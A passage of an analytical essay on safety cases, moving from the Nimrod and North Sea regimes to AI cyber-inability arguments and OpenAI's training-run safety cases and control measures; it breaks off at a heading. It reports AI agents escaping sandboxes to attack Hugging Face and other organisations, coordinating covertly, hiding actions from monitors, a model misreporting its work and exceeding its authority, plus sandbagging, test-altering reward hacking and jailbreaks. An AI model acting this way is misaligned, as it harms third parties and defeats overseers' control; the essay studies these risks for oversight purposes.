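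Haddon-Cave concluded that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because of its long record. They therefore treated the work as a paperwork exercise and missed the fire risks from a hot-air duct and the in-flight refuelling equipment. But a good record is weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters. Even 30 years without a catastrophic fire would be consistent with a risk of almost 10 percent a year across the fleet. The record also couldn't show that modifications made partway through those years were as safe as the original design.

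The Haddon-Cave review found that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss of the aircraft, as quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. The failure was more serious because the ministry had paid for the kind of analysis it needed. In a later speech, *"Piper 25" Oil & Gas UK Conference*, published by the Judiciary of England and Wales, Haddon-Cave also blamed funding cuts and a major reorganisation for distracting the ministry.

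### Leveson's objection and the replies

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is probably the best-known critic of safety cases. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016), she points out that certification systems differ greatly in how they decide whether a risk is acceptable and what evidence they require. According to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), one of her main objections is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion already reached.

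An engineer who has to argue that a fuel system is safe will naturally collect records of successful tests and years of uneventful flights, while one who has to find out how it could start a fire will look for places where leaking fuel could reach something hot. Both could be honest and competent, but the second is more likely to find the kind of flaw that destroyed XV230.

The person reviewing the case can have the same problem. In a mailing-list discussion, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), Andrew Rae summarises Leveson's concern that regulators adopt the mindset of the people presenting the evidence instead of challenging it. Peter Ladkin asks in reply why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs would not have the same bias. *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, another post to the list, says that some companies present the same arguments for the same equipment under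 both systems, and reports no systematic bias in how assessors approach safety cases.

These replies make it less likely that the bias is unique to safety cases. They are much weaker evidence that it is harmless, since people rarely notice their own bias. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some criticisms of safety cases as based on false premises, but accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research suggesting that producing a safety case without this bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible.

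The practical defence is to assign somebody else to find faults. HSE's 588 notes show that a regulator can do this and does not simply accept what an operator tells it, but the notes cannot show which hazards both HSE and the operators overlooked.

### What the offshore regime depends on

The Nimrod safety case failed despite having an independent adviser, and the Ministry of Defence both flew the aircraft and helped to write the case. Offshore, the government let the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which had no role in promoting oil production, decide whether to accept a safety case, and paid for enough specialists to question the operators' engineers. Rena Steinzor, a law professor, has criticised safety cases for depending on the regulatory culture around them, according to *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018). An offshore safety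 case would have been worth much less if HSE had lacked the staff to examine it or the independence to object.

HSE's objections also had legal force. In Oil & Gas Journal's *Safety Management Changing in U.K. North Sea*, a BP manager said that failing to meet the requirements could lead to a shutdown with enormous commercial consequences. An owner could move a mobile rig to another country, but could not operate it in British waters without an accepted safety case.

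The regime works best for hazards that engineers already understand. The regulations define major accidents largely in terms of familiar events such as fires, explosions, loss of control of a well and structural failure. Engineers can study how these events happen and estimate how often they occur. Even so, HSE listed the quality of risk models and data, for example on ship collisions, as a problem the industry still had to solve. The calculation also omits any hazard that nobody has thought of, which makes the total risk look lower than it is.

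Finally, a platform has to remain much the same as the one described in its safety case. The regulator normally has six months to assess a new platform and three months to assess a major change, whereas AI developers can replace a frontier model within months. Even offshore, HSE complained that some companies had submitted their design safety cases too late for its comments to have much effect on the project. A case submitted earlier would contain less detail, because the company would not yet have made many of the decisions that HSE needed to assess.

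## A safety case that a model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack

A safety case for a frontier model can go out of date quickly, because new models tend to be better at tasks that their developers had argued the previous models could not do. In November 2024, researchers published a template for arguing that a model is not good enough at hacking to pose an unacceptable risk. By April 2026, a model had taken over a simulated company network without human help.

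Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) set out the argument step by step in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. Some of them worked at GovAI and others at what is now the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the British government.

### From the top claim to the evidence

A developer writes a safety case before a major decision such as a release, someone else reviews it, and the people responsible then decide. *Safety cases for frontier AI*, by Buhl and colleagues, says those decision-makers should assume that the system is unsafe until the developer has argued convincingly that it is safe.

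Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case whose objective is that the model's chance of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people stays below one in 10 million a year. The developer leaves a margin for a year of better prompting and tools and for some further training. Once improvements have used up that margin, the case expires and the developer must write a new one.

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) name the three usual arguments: inability (the model could not cause a catastrophe), control (safeguards would prevent one) and trustworthiness (the model would not attempt one). They add a fourth, deference, in which credible AI advisers judge the system safe.

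Goemans and colleagues chose to argue from inability because it is the simplest and best understood kind of safety argument. They start with a claim too broad to test and break it down until they reach claims that evidence can support. They do this by splitting a risk into parts or by replacing a claim about the real world with a claim about a test. Each step relies on an assumption, for example that the list of parts is complete or that the test resembles a real attack. They also list defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence.

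| Step | What the developer claims | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top claim | Releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk | The claims below, for every relevant kind of attack | The developer has overlooked a kind of attack |
| Risk model | The model cannot give an amateur the skills of a junior professional | Threat research and outside experts | Governments keep some attack methods secret |
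| Proxy tasks | Anyone who could carry out the real attack would do well on these tasks | Trials with people of known skill | The developer picked tasks the model does badly on |
| Test | The model's results are below the threshold | Scores, transcripts and independent review | The testers did not draw out the model's full ability |

### One attack worked through

A risk model in this template consists of an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst, has up to $1,000 and several weeks to find and exploit software flaws in critical infrastructure such as a water supply. The developer has to argue that the AI model would not raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years of professional experience.

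Goemans and colleagues pick the easiest harmful scenarios, reasoning that a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to be a serious concern in harder ones. This inference is weaker than it looks, because a model that confuses an amateur could still save an expert weeks of work.

Nobody can safely test the model on a real water company, so the developer uses proxy tasks. The template relies on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string of characters. One set tests whether it can find flaws, and another whether it can exploit them. The developer sets the threshold by measuring how well people at each skill level do with only internet search.

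The developer can then test the model working alone, test it with hints from a person, or run a trial in which amateurs use it as an assistant. An amateur with some technical skill could build an automated hacking agent around the model, so a trial that gives participants only a chat window might miss part of the danger.

The template contains no results, so the figures in this example are invented. Suppose amateurs solve 10 percent of the exploitation challenges unaided and apprentices solve 40 percent. If amateurs with the model solve 15 percent, and the flaw-finding challenges give a similar result, the developer concludes that the model does not raise amateurs to the level of apprentices. The developer then repeats the process for other attackers and methods. If every result is below its threshold, the developer concludes that the risk from known kinds of attack is acceptable.

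The 40 percent line is a capability threshold, so a developer that makes an inability case still has to decide which level of ability is dangerous and measure whether the model has reached it. The safety case also requires the developer to explain why it set the threshold there.

This method cannot cover kinds of attack that nobody has thought of. For those, Goemans and colleagues propose that the developer monitor how people use the model, revise the safety case if new risks appear, and be ready to take the model offline. They acknowledge that the harm could happen before anyone reacts, and that a company has strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

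### What ten failures can establish

Now suppose that testers ask a model to carry out a complete attack ten times and it fails every time. If its chance of success on each independent attempt is *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which that many failures would happen only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

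| Attempts without a success | Upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

A model that fails ten times in a row could still have a success rate of about 26 percent. At that rate, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 95 percent chance of at least one success. The same is true for any number of tests, because *n* failures in a row cannot rule out a success rate that would give an attacker a 95 percent chance of succeeding within *n* attempts. Testers therefore learn little about a determined attacker unless they make many more attempts than the attacker would. To show with 95 percent confidence that an attacker with ten tries has at most a 5 percent chance of getting in, they would need about 585 failures in a row.

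Even this bound applies only to the prompts, tools and computing budget that the testers used. Suppose a model succeeds in 1 percent of attempts with the testers' software and in 40 percent with better software written by a criminal group. If the testers make ten attempts, all will probably fail, and they will report an upper bound of 26 percent, well below the criminal group's 40 percent. More attempts cannot correct for weak elicitation, the failure to draw out what a model can do. Ten more failures would lower the bound to 14 percent, even further from 40 percent.

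Goemans and colleagues propose that testers keep improving the prompts and tools, and train the model further on examples of successful attacks, until the gains become small. They also consider sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. This training makes sandbagging harder to sustain, but the training can fail if the examples are poor, and a government might have better examples than the testers. They therefore recommend setting the threshold low enough to allow for abilities that the tests missed.

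### How the argument expired

AISI built a more realistic test called The Last Ones, in which a model has to steal data from a protected database on a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI groups into nine milestones, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a set-up in which a fairly standard AI agent has ordinary hacking tools and up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

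Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 of the 32 steps on average. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to finish the whole attack. It did so in three of ten attempts in April 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

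A developer that counted only completed attacks would have seen only failures until then, although Opus 4.6 was already getting halfway. That count can miss progress on a long attack because one failed step can ruin the whole attempt. Suppose, for simplicity, that a model has the same chance of getting past each step and has to start again if it fails. With a 90 percent chance per step, it would finish 32 steps in about 3 percent of attempts, and ten attempts would probably all fail. With a 98 percent chance, it would finish about 52 percent of the time. A modest improvement can therefore invalidate an inability argument, so developers should track partial progress as well as completed attacks.

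The April result was limited because the network was weakly defended and nobody was watching for intruders. However, the models' scores kept rising up to the 100-million-token limit, so a higher limit might have produced more successes.

In later tests, Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reported in May. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six could be chance. But Mythos Preview also completed a simulated attack on industrial control systems in three of ten attempts, after failing to complete it in April.

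The apprentice threshold in the template had probably become unusable even earlier. Success on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9 percent in 2023 to around 50 percent in 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Mythos Preview solved about 85 percent. A developer would find it hard to argue that a model that solves such tasks alone leaves an amateur attacking a water company well short of an apprentice's skills, though the model might still be of limited use to that person.

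A developer could instead make the narrower claim that its model cannot break into a well-secured network. AISI spent five months building a test of that claim, called Zero Energy. Its simulated company has stronger protections than the one in The Last Ones, and AISI did not plant a route for the attacker to find. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would succeed.

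On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. By the same formula as before, 12 successes out of 12 give 95 percent confidence that GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate in this set-up is at least 78 percent. A typical run cost $168, so the amateur in the template could pay for five runs with $1,000.

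The result doesn't mean that the model could break into any company. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several ways the test was easier than a real attack. No security team was responding, AISI had turned off one group of Windows protections for technical reasons, and a configuration mistake let the models reach internal systems more easily than AISI intended. A developer could still try to argue that its model cannot evade a competent security team.

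A single success shows that a model can do something under the test conditions, but even many failures may only mean that nobody has found the right approach. AISI described its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

### From inability to safeguards

Once a model has the dangerous ability, the developer has to argue that its safeguards will prevent harm. OpenAI's reasons for releasing GPT-6 Astra included the model's refusals and limits on suspicious accounts. AISI switched off the safeguards for Zero Energy, so the result does not contradict those reasons, but it does mean that much more depends on the safeguards.

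Theft also matters more when a safety case relies on safeguards. A stolen copy of a model that cannot carry out a serious attack adds little danger, but a thief who removes a model's safeguards has something close to the model that AISI tested. The developer therefore has to cover the protection of the weights in its safety case, and it can hardly rely on safeguards for a model whose weights anyone can download.

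Safeguards are improving, but they are not reliable enough to establish safety on their own. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology reports that the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, but that they could still get around the protections of every system they tested. Buhl and colleagues warned in 2024 that developers had no well-established way to support arguments other than inability. They concluded that a developer should not deploy a sufficiently dangerous model until it can make an adequate case. A developer that follows this advice might have to hold back a model when its inability argument fails, so it needs to prepare the next argument before the model reaches the threshold.

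### What safety engineers object to

AI researchers justify safety cases partly by their record in older industries. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan of the University of York argue that this record is relevant only if AI developers adopt the methods behind it, and that so far they mostly have not.

They mainly object that AI safety cases start too late. An aircraft engine is safe enough to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and bird-strike tests are only one part of the case for its safety. AI researchers, they say, mostly argue that a finished model is safe because testers could not find a serious problem.

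Feakins and colleagues want developers to start the safety case before training and keep it up to date until they retire the model. To deal with weapons knowledge, a developer would first look at the training data. Since it cannot remove everything dangerous from the data, it would then train the model to refuse, add further protections, and have someone take responsibility for the remaining risk. Without this work, they warn, a safety case can become a paperwork exercise, as the Nimrod case did.

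They also accuse AI researchers of misusing particular techniques. Clymer and colleagues suggest turning good arguments into fixed standards, although the point of a safety case is to avoid rigid rules. They also recommend reviewing safety cases together with "risk cases", which make the opposing argument. According to Feakins and colleagues, the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases, and authorities including Britain's Ministry of Defence have rejected risk cases.

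They also object to how Goemans and colleagues support the claim that a model poses no unacceptable risk of new kinds of attack. The template places evidence directly under this claim, without an argument to connect them. This omission matters because monitoring shows, at best, that the developer would notice a new attack, not that the model cannot invent one. The developer therefore also needs to argue that it could react before much harm occurred. Goemans and colleagues list the possibility of reacting too late as a defeater, but they do not resolve it.

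The criticism about timing is only partly fair. Buhl and colleagues describe a safety case as a living document that developers should begin during development and update after release. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that they discuss this briefly. Goemans and colleagues limited their template to deployment but acknowledged that decisions about training matter too, and OpenAI has since taken up the idea of safety cases for training runs.

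A better defence of the AI researchers is that nobody understands how training produces a model's abilities well enough to argue from its design, as an engineer can with an engine, so developers have to rely more on tests. This explains why AI safety cases are weak, but it doesn't make them stronger. Starting the safety case before training, as proposed, would also have helped with the problem of expiry, because a company that trains a model to write better software can expect it to become better at hacking and could have planned for that.

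AI reviewers can use risk cases to argue the opposite case, which is a practical defence against confirmation bias, so the rejection of risk cases elsewhere is not a convincing reason to avoid them.

### Who should review a case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) tried this approach on another inability argument. Google DeepMind had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. The company claimed that a model would need both a basic understanding of its own situation and the ability to act as stealthily as the most skilled humans. Tests suggested that Gemini lacked these abilities.

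The reviewers wrote three counter-cases arguing that the model was not safe to deploy. They pointed out that an employee or a model might not need stealth to do enormous damage. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without anyone hiding anything. The reviewers also found that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini did badly on those tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack the abilities in real use.

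The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind and did not see its internal risk analysis, so the company may have had answers to some of these criticisms. They were also unsure whether DeepMind had used the document to decide on a release or had written it only as research. Even so, the CrowdStrike example challenges a central premise of the argument, and the reviewers could make that criticism only because DeepMind had published its reasoning.

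*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) distinguishes checking whether a company followed its own framework from checking whether the framework is good enough. For example, a compliance reviewer could confirm that a developer ran all ten of the hacking tests it promised, but only a reviewer assessing adequacy would judge whether ten was enough or whether the testers had used good tools.

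Reviewers need access to the underlying evidence to assess an inability case. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that independent auditors examine confidential information securely and publish conclusions that others can rely on, so that governments do not have to supply all the expertise. Such audits would suit an inability case, because its critical details include the prompts, tools and transcripts of failed attempts. However, an auditor without legal powers can only report that a case is inadequate.

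*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would eventually give a regulator the final decision on whether to release a potentially high-risk model, based on independent tests. The regulator could demand more tests or stronger safeguards first. These proposals are compatible, since specialists could judge the evidence while a public body decides how much risk is acceptable. Goemans and colleagues also assume that someone outside the safety case sets the acceptable level of risk.

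Limited time may be less of an obstacle to a review than it seems. Barrett and colleagues had six people working about one day a week for three months. The same team could have finished in less than three weeks working full time. That estimate covers only one round of comments, though, and most of the team's criticisms would have needed a reply. Building the tests can take longer than reviewing the argument. AISI took five months to build Zero Energy, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it the first time AISI used the test.

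## OpenAI's safety cases for training runs

Goemans and colleagues wrote their template for decisions about releasing a model. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into another company's systems before any decision about release. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models twice in three months. On 28 September, it proposed that developers document the safety of a training run before continuing it, ideally in a safety case.

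### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test got around restrictions meant to keep them off the internet and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a popular website for sharing AI models and datasets. The agents were running with reduced safeguards, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scorer worked.

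Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's technical report on the incident says the company found out on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible.

OpenAI's release rules could not have prevented the break-in. The Preparedness Framework required safeguards against severe harm during development only for Critical models, and OpenAI had not yet designated any model as Critical. OpenAI also uses capability tests to decide which safeguards a model needs, so a model can do damage during a test before the company has decided which ones apply. A break-in at one company also falls far short of the severe harm the framework covers.

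OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with the law, has a similar gap. It covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally and, "in some cases", models used internally that might get around human oversight. The second category nearly describes the July attack, but the framework lets OpenAI decide which cases count.

OpenAI's agents had also broken into Australia's public health insurance system and a packaging service for Ruby programmers, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

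### The September incident and the second pause

On 20 September, a research model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access and contacted a public chatbot. OpenAI says its monitoring model detected this, as reported in The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. The pause ended on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI gave its account of the restart on 23 October.

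During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and other weaknesses that let them escape their sandboxes, the closed environments models run in, and reach the internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and cut frontier training off from the live internet. It said it had found no route out that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which leaves open whether a harder route exists.

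On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another group that evaluates AI safety, reported that in a pilot review earlier in the year they had found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

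If OpenAI had claimed in a safety case on 19 September that its models could not reach the internet, the claim would have been false. The monitor worked better than the sandbox that day. But the company can find out how many incidents its monitors missed only by searching old records or having outsiders look for them.

### Why training needs its own case

In reinforcement learning, a model might be given the task of repairing a program until it passes ten tests. It could repair the program or alter the tests so that they always pass. If the automated grader rewards both, training reinforces the cheating too. Training can therefore create the bad behaviour that a developer would look for before release, and a model that can use software tools can already act on it during training.

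OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings complexity that makes the rigour of aviation or nuclear power hard to match. OpenAI thus admits that the documents it can write now may not justify the confidence people associate with the term "safety case".

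The technical guidelines cover alignment, containment and monitoring.

For alignment, OpenAI wants developers to find and repair faulty training tasks, with AI agents and people checking the data, and to penalise models that exploit a task. It also wants them to track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and to set thresholds at which a bad result blocks further work. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI would also prevent automated graders from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning. If a grader punished a model for writing "I will alter the tests", the model might learn to alter them without writing it, and monitors would then lose one of their best sources of evidence.

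Containment means securing both the sandboxes and the research systems that host them. OpenAI recommends doing a safety analysis and then using models from frontier training runs to attack its own defences. It also recommends testing any service that a model could reach. Developers should keep tamper-proof records of what agents do so that investigators can reconstruct an incident.

Under the monitoring guidelines, monitors should have high recall, which means catching a large share of the misbehaviour that occurs. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the system should pause the run automatically. This is a sensible default because it keeps a dangerous run from continuing when engineers are asleep or too busy to respond.

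High recall can, however, come with many false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents take a million actions and 100 of them are harmful. A monitor that catches 99 percent of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the others will produce 99 real alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so only about one alert in 11 is real. Staff who get used to false alarms may acknowledge alerts quickly without investigating them, and an automatic pause does not protect against that.

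The three kinds of protection are also less independent than they look. Suppose a model escapes its sandbox in one run in ten and the monitors miss one escape in ten. If these failures are independent, one run in 100 has an unnoticed escape. But a model skilled enough to escape may also be good at avoiding detection. If the monitors miss half of its escapes, one run in 20 has an unnoticed escape. A good safety case would therefore include tests of the protections together, against a model that is trying to defeat all of them.

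### Who can stop a run

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (卜), a detailed Chinese account of the September guidelines, describes how OpenAI wants safety cases reviewed. Someone other than the case's main author writes a dissent report, looking for weaknesses in the argument and assessing the risk separately. The training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head or a vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any of them can veto the run.

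The dissent report addresses the confirmation bias that worried Leveson by making it somebody's job to find faults. The vetoes are also stricter than the approval process in the Preparedness Framework, under which the chief executive can act without the Safety Advisory Group. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI and has a stake in its success. Mowshowitz would ideally also give vetoes to the board and to members of the technical staff, so that one level of management does not hold them all.

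The senior leader in charge of a run is accountable for the safety case, and OpenAI wants this accountability to count in performance reviews. That could make leaders more careful, but it could also make them less willing to report problems if the company penalises incidents rather than the failure to disclose them. The guidelines also call for a plan to pause every affected run if a discovery, such as a security flaw, invalidates a safety case.

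After a serious incident, OpenAI would investigate what in the training produced the behaviour, publish the conclusions and notify affected third parties as soon as possible. Mowshowitz thinks an attempt should count as an incident even if a safeguard blocks it or the model gives up. He is right that such attempts are valuable evidence, since a company that counted only successful escapes could credit its training when it had only been lucky. He also considers the whole list a great improvement on current practice but not enough to make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

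In November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, which assigns every research job an identifier and checks that the job still has permission before a model produces more output. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must be linked to an approved safety case. Control Room can cut off a job within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop, and if Control Room itself fails, it denies all requests.

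This makes it harder for a researcher to ignore a decision to stop, but does not improve the decision itself. The 35 seconds begin only once a person or a monitor decides to intervene. As CIOL points out, OpenAI has not published independent results on how well the system works, or said how often the system has stopped a job.

### From research to release

The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. OpenAI's post of 18 November, *Managing frontier AI risk*, extends the approach to research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move from one stage to the next.

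During research, OpenAI relies heavily on containment, although it says it learned from the Hugging Face attack not to depend on sandboxes alone. Once employees start using the model, it can reach more of the internet, the company's Slack messages, its code and its internal systems, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Blocking all of this would make the model useless for most of the work, so OpenAI depends more on the model's alignment and on live monitoring. At the third stage, OpenAI also has to protect against misuse by the public.

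The stages address the main gap that the July attack exposed, because a model now needs a review before employees can use it widely. That review matters more as companies use their models to write code and run experiments. A model with access to the code for its own monitors could do more damage inside OpenAI than through a public chat service.

The post is less definite about who reviews the evidence. The Safety Advisory Group may take part but is not required to in every case, and a committee of the board oversees the process. OpenAI therefore added a check between research and internal use without giving anyone outside the company the power to block that use.

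### The withdrawal of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, the day it published the training guidelines, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model did worse than GPT-6 Astra on two kinds of alignment test. It was less honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it tended to exceed its authority, continuing without permission or using outside tools even when this might be unsafe. Mowshowitz quotes the Wall Street Journal, whose account of both problems came from Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems.

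An agent that falsely reports that it ran a safety check is dangerous even if it never attacks anyone, because its user will rely on the result. The danger is greater if the agent also exceeds its authority, because the user may not know there is anything to check.

The model had improved in one respect, being less likely to give up on a hard task, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. A more persistent model may also be more inclined to work around a missing permission, though OpenAI has not said this was the cause. The company planned to investigate and to reuse the same base model, with further reinforcement learning that rewards the right behaviour.

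It is unclear whether a written criterion stopped the release. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Jain as saying that safety and alignment involve "a trade-off" and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Deception and exceeding authority are not among the three capability categories in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, but they could still affect the judgement it requires that a highly capable model's safeguards are good enough. On the public evidence, OpenAI made a judgement, possibly informed by internal numerical thresholds, and no published rule required it to withdraw the model.

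The press accounts also do not name the person who made the final decision. Jain explained it, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it part of the normal course of business because the model would not have been good for users. If he was right, the decision is weaker evidence of restraint than it looks, since a company has commercial reasons not to sell an agent that misleads its customers. A harder test of restraint would be a model that users love but that poses a serious risk to other people.

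Still, on the day Anthropic released a competing model, OpenAI gave up a launch that was about a month away. It also told the public why. But OpenAI based the decision on pre-release tests, so the decision provides little evidence about whether a training safety case would have stopped the run that produced the model.

### What outsiders can see and refuse

OpenAI has published its guidelines, an outline of the three stages and accounts of several incidents. It does not appear to have published a complete safety case for a training run, a dissent report, or the scores that would block further work. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether anyone has ever used a veto, or what evidence was enough to restart training on 1 October, three days after the guidelines came out.

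Some outsiders will have more access. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, which Mowshowitz describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Transluce will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's alignment tests and see documentation from its safety cases. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research will have a team of six at the company for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

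The terms give Apollo some independence. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it cannot request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although those are the models the new internal stage is meant to control.

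Mowshowitz welcomes the assessments but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise in September to give embedded evaluators employee-like access. The projects are short, and the assessors cannot read the company's Slack or talk to whomever they like. None of them is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Assessors also have no power to stop a run, even if they discover that its safety case is wrong.

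The table compares OpenAI's process with the one for North Sea platforms.

| | OpenAI training runs | North Sea platforms |
|---|---|---|
| When a case must exist | Before frontier reinforcement learning starts or continues | Before the platform operates |
| Who looks for faults | A colleague who writes a dissent report | The regulator's specialists, with an independent verifier for critical equipment |
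| Who can reject the case | Senior leaders at OpenAI | The regulator |
| What happens if nobody accepts it | The run would break OpenAI's own rules | Operation is illegal |
| Who can change the rules | OpenAI | The government |

A regulator would have to adapt the offshore process, which allows six months to assess a new platform, because reinforcement learning changes a model continually and may give it new abilities during a run. The regulator might review the parts that change more slowly, such as the sandboxes, the monitors and the conditions for an automatic pause. The developer could then continue training within those limits and ask for another review before loosening them. This would leave much of the alignment argument to the developer but put an outsider in charge of the protections that failed in July.

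Courts can also stop a company, though they are poorly suited to judging a safety case. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state court to halt OpenAI's development work until third parties had approved its safeguards. OpenAI replied that it was open to working with states on industry-wide policies. At the end of November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model was about to pass a set capability limit. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they left open how anyone would enforce this and what governments would do.

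Without a regulator, the process depends heavily on employees who are willing to object. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and wrote in October that AI companies were not "nearly careful enough". The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he blamed the culture rather than a missing rule, and said that rushing from one launch to the next left too little room for care. The same rush could turn a dissent report into a formality.

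Around the same time, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. One of them, Jasmine Wang, had co-led its safety cases programme, and another, Tomek Korbak, had been METR's main technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that they had acted within the company's norms and that their dismissal would make colleagues afraid to work openly with outside experts. OpenAI replied that they had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

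The public evidence does not show who is right about the dismissals. Even if OpenAI had good grounds, the next person who has to write a dissent report may wonder how much they can safely share with METR. OpenAI could reduce that fear by publishing clear rules on what employees may tell outside assessors, which the three researchers also requested.

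## State transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois

OpenAI wrote the rules for its training runs and can change them, but since January 2026 California has been able to fine a large developer that breaks its published safety framework. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect in January 2027. None of the three laws forbids releasing a dangerous model, although a bill that California's legislature passed in 2024 would have.

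### The veto of SB 1047

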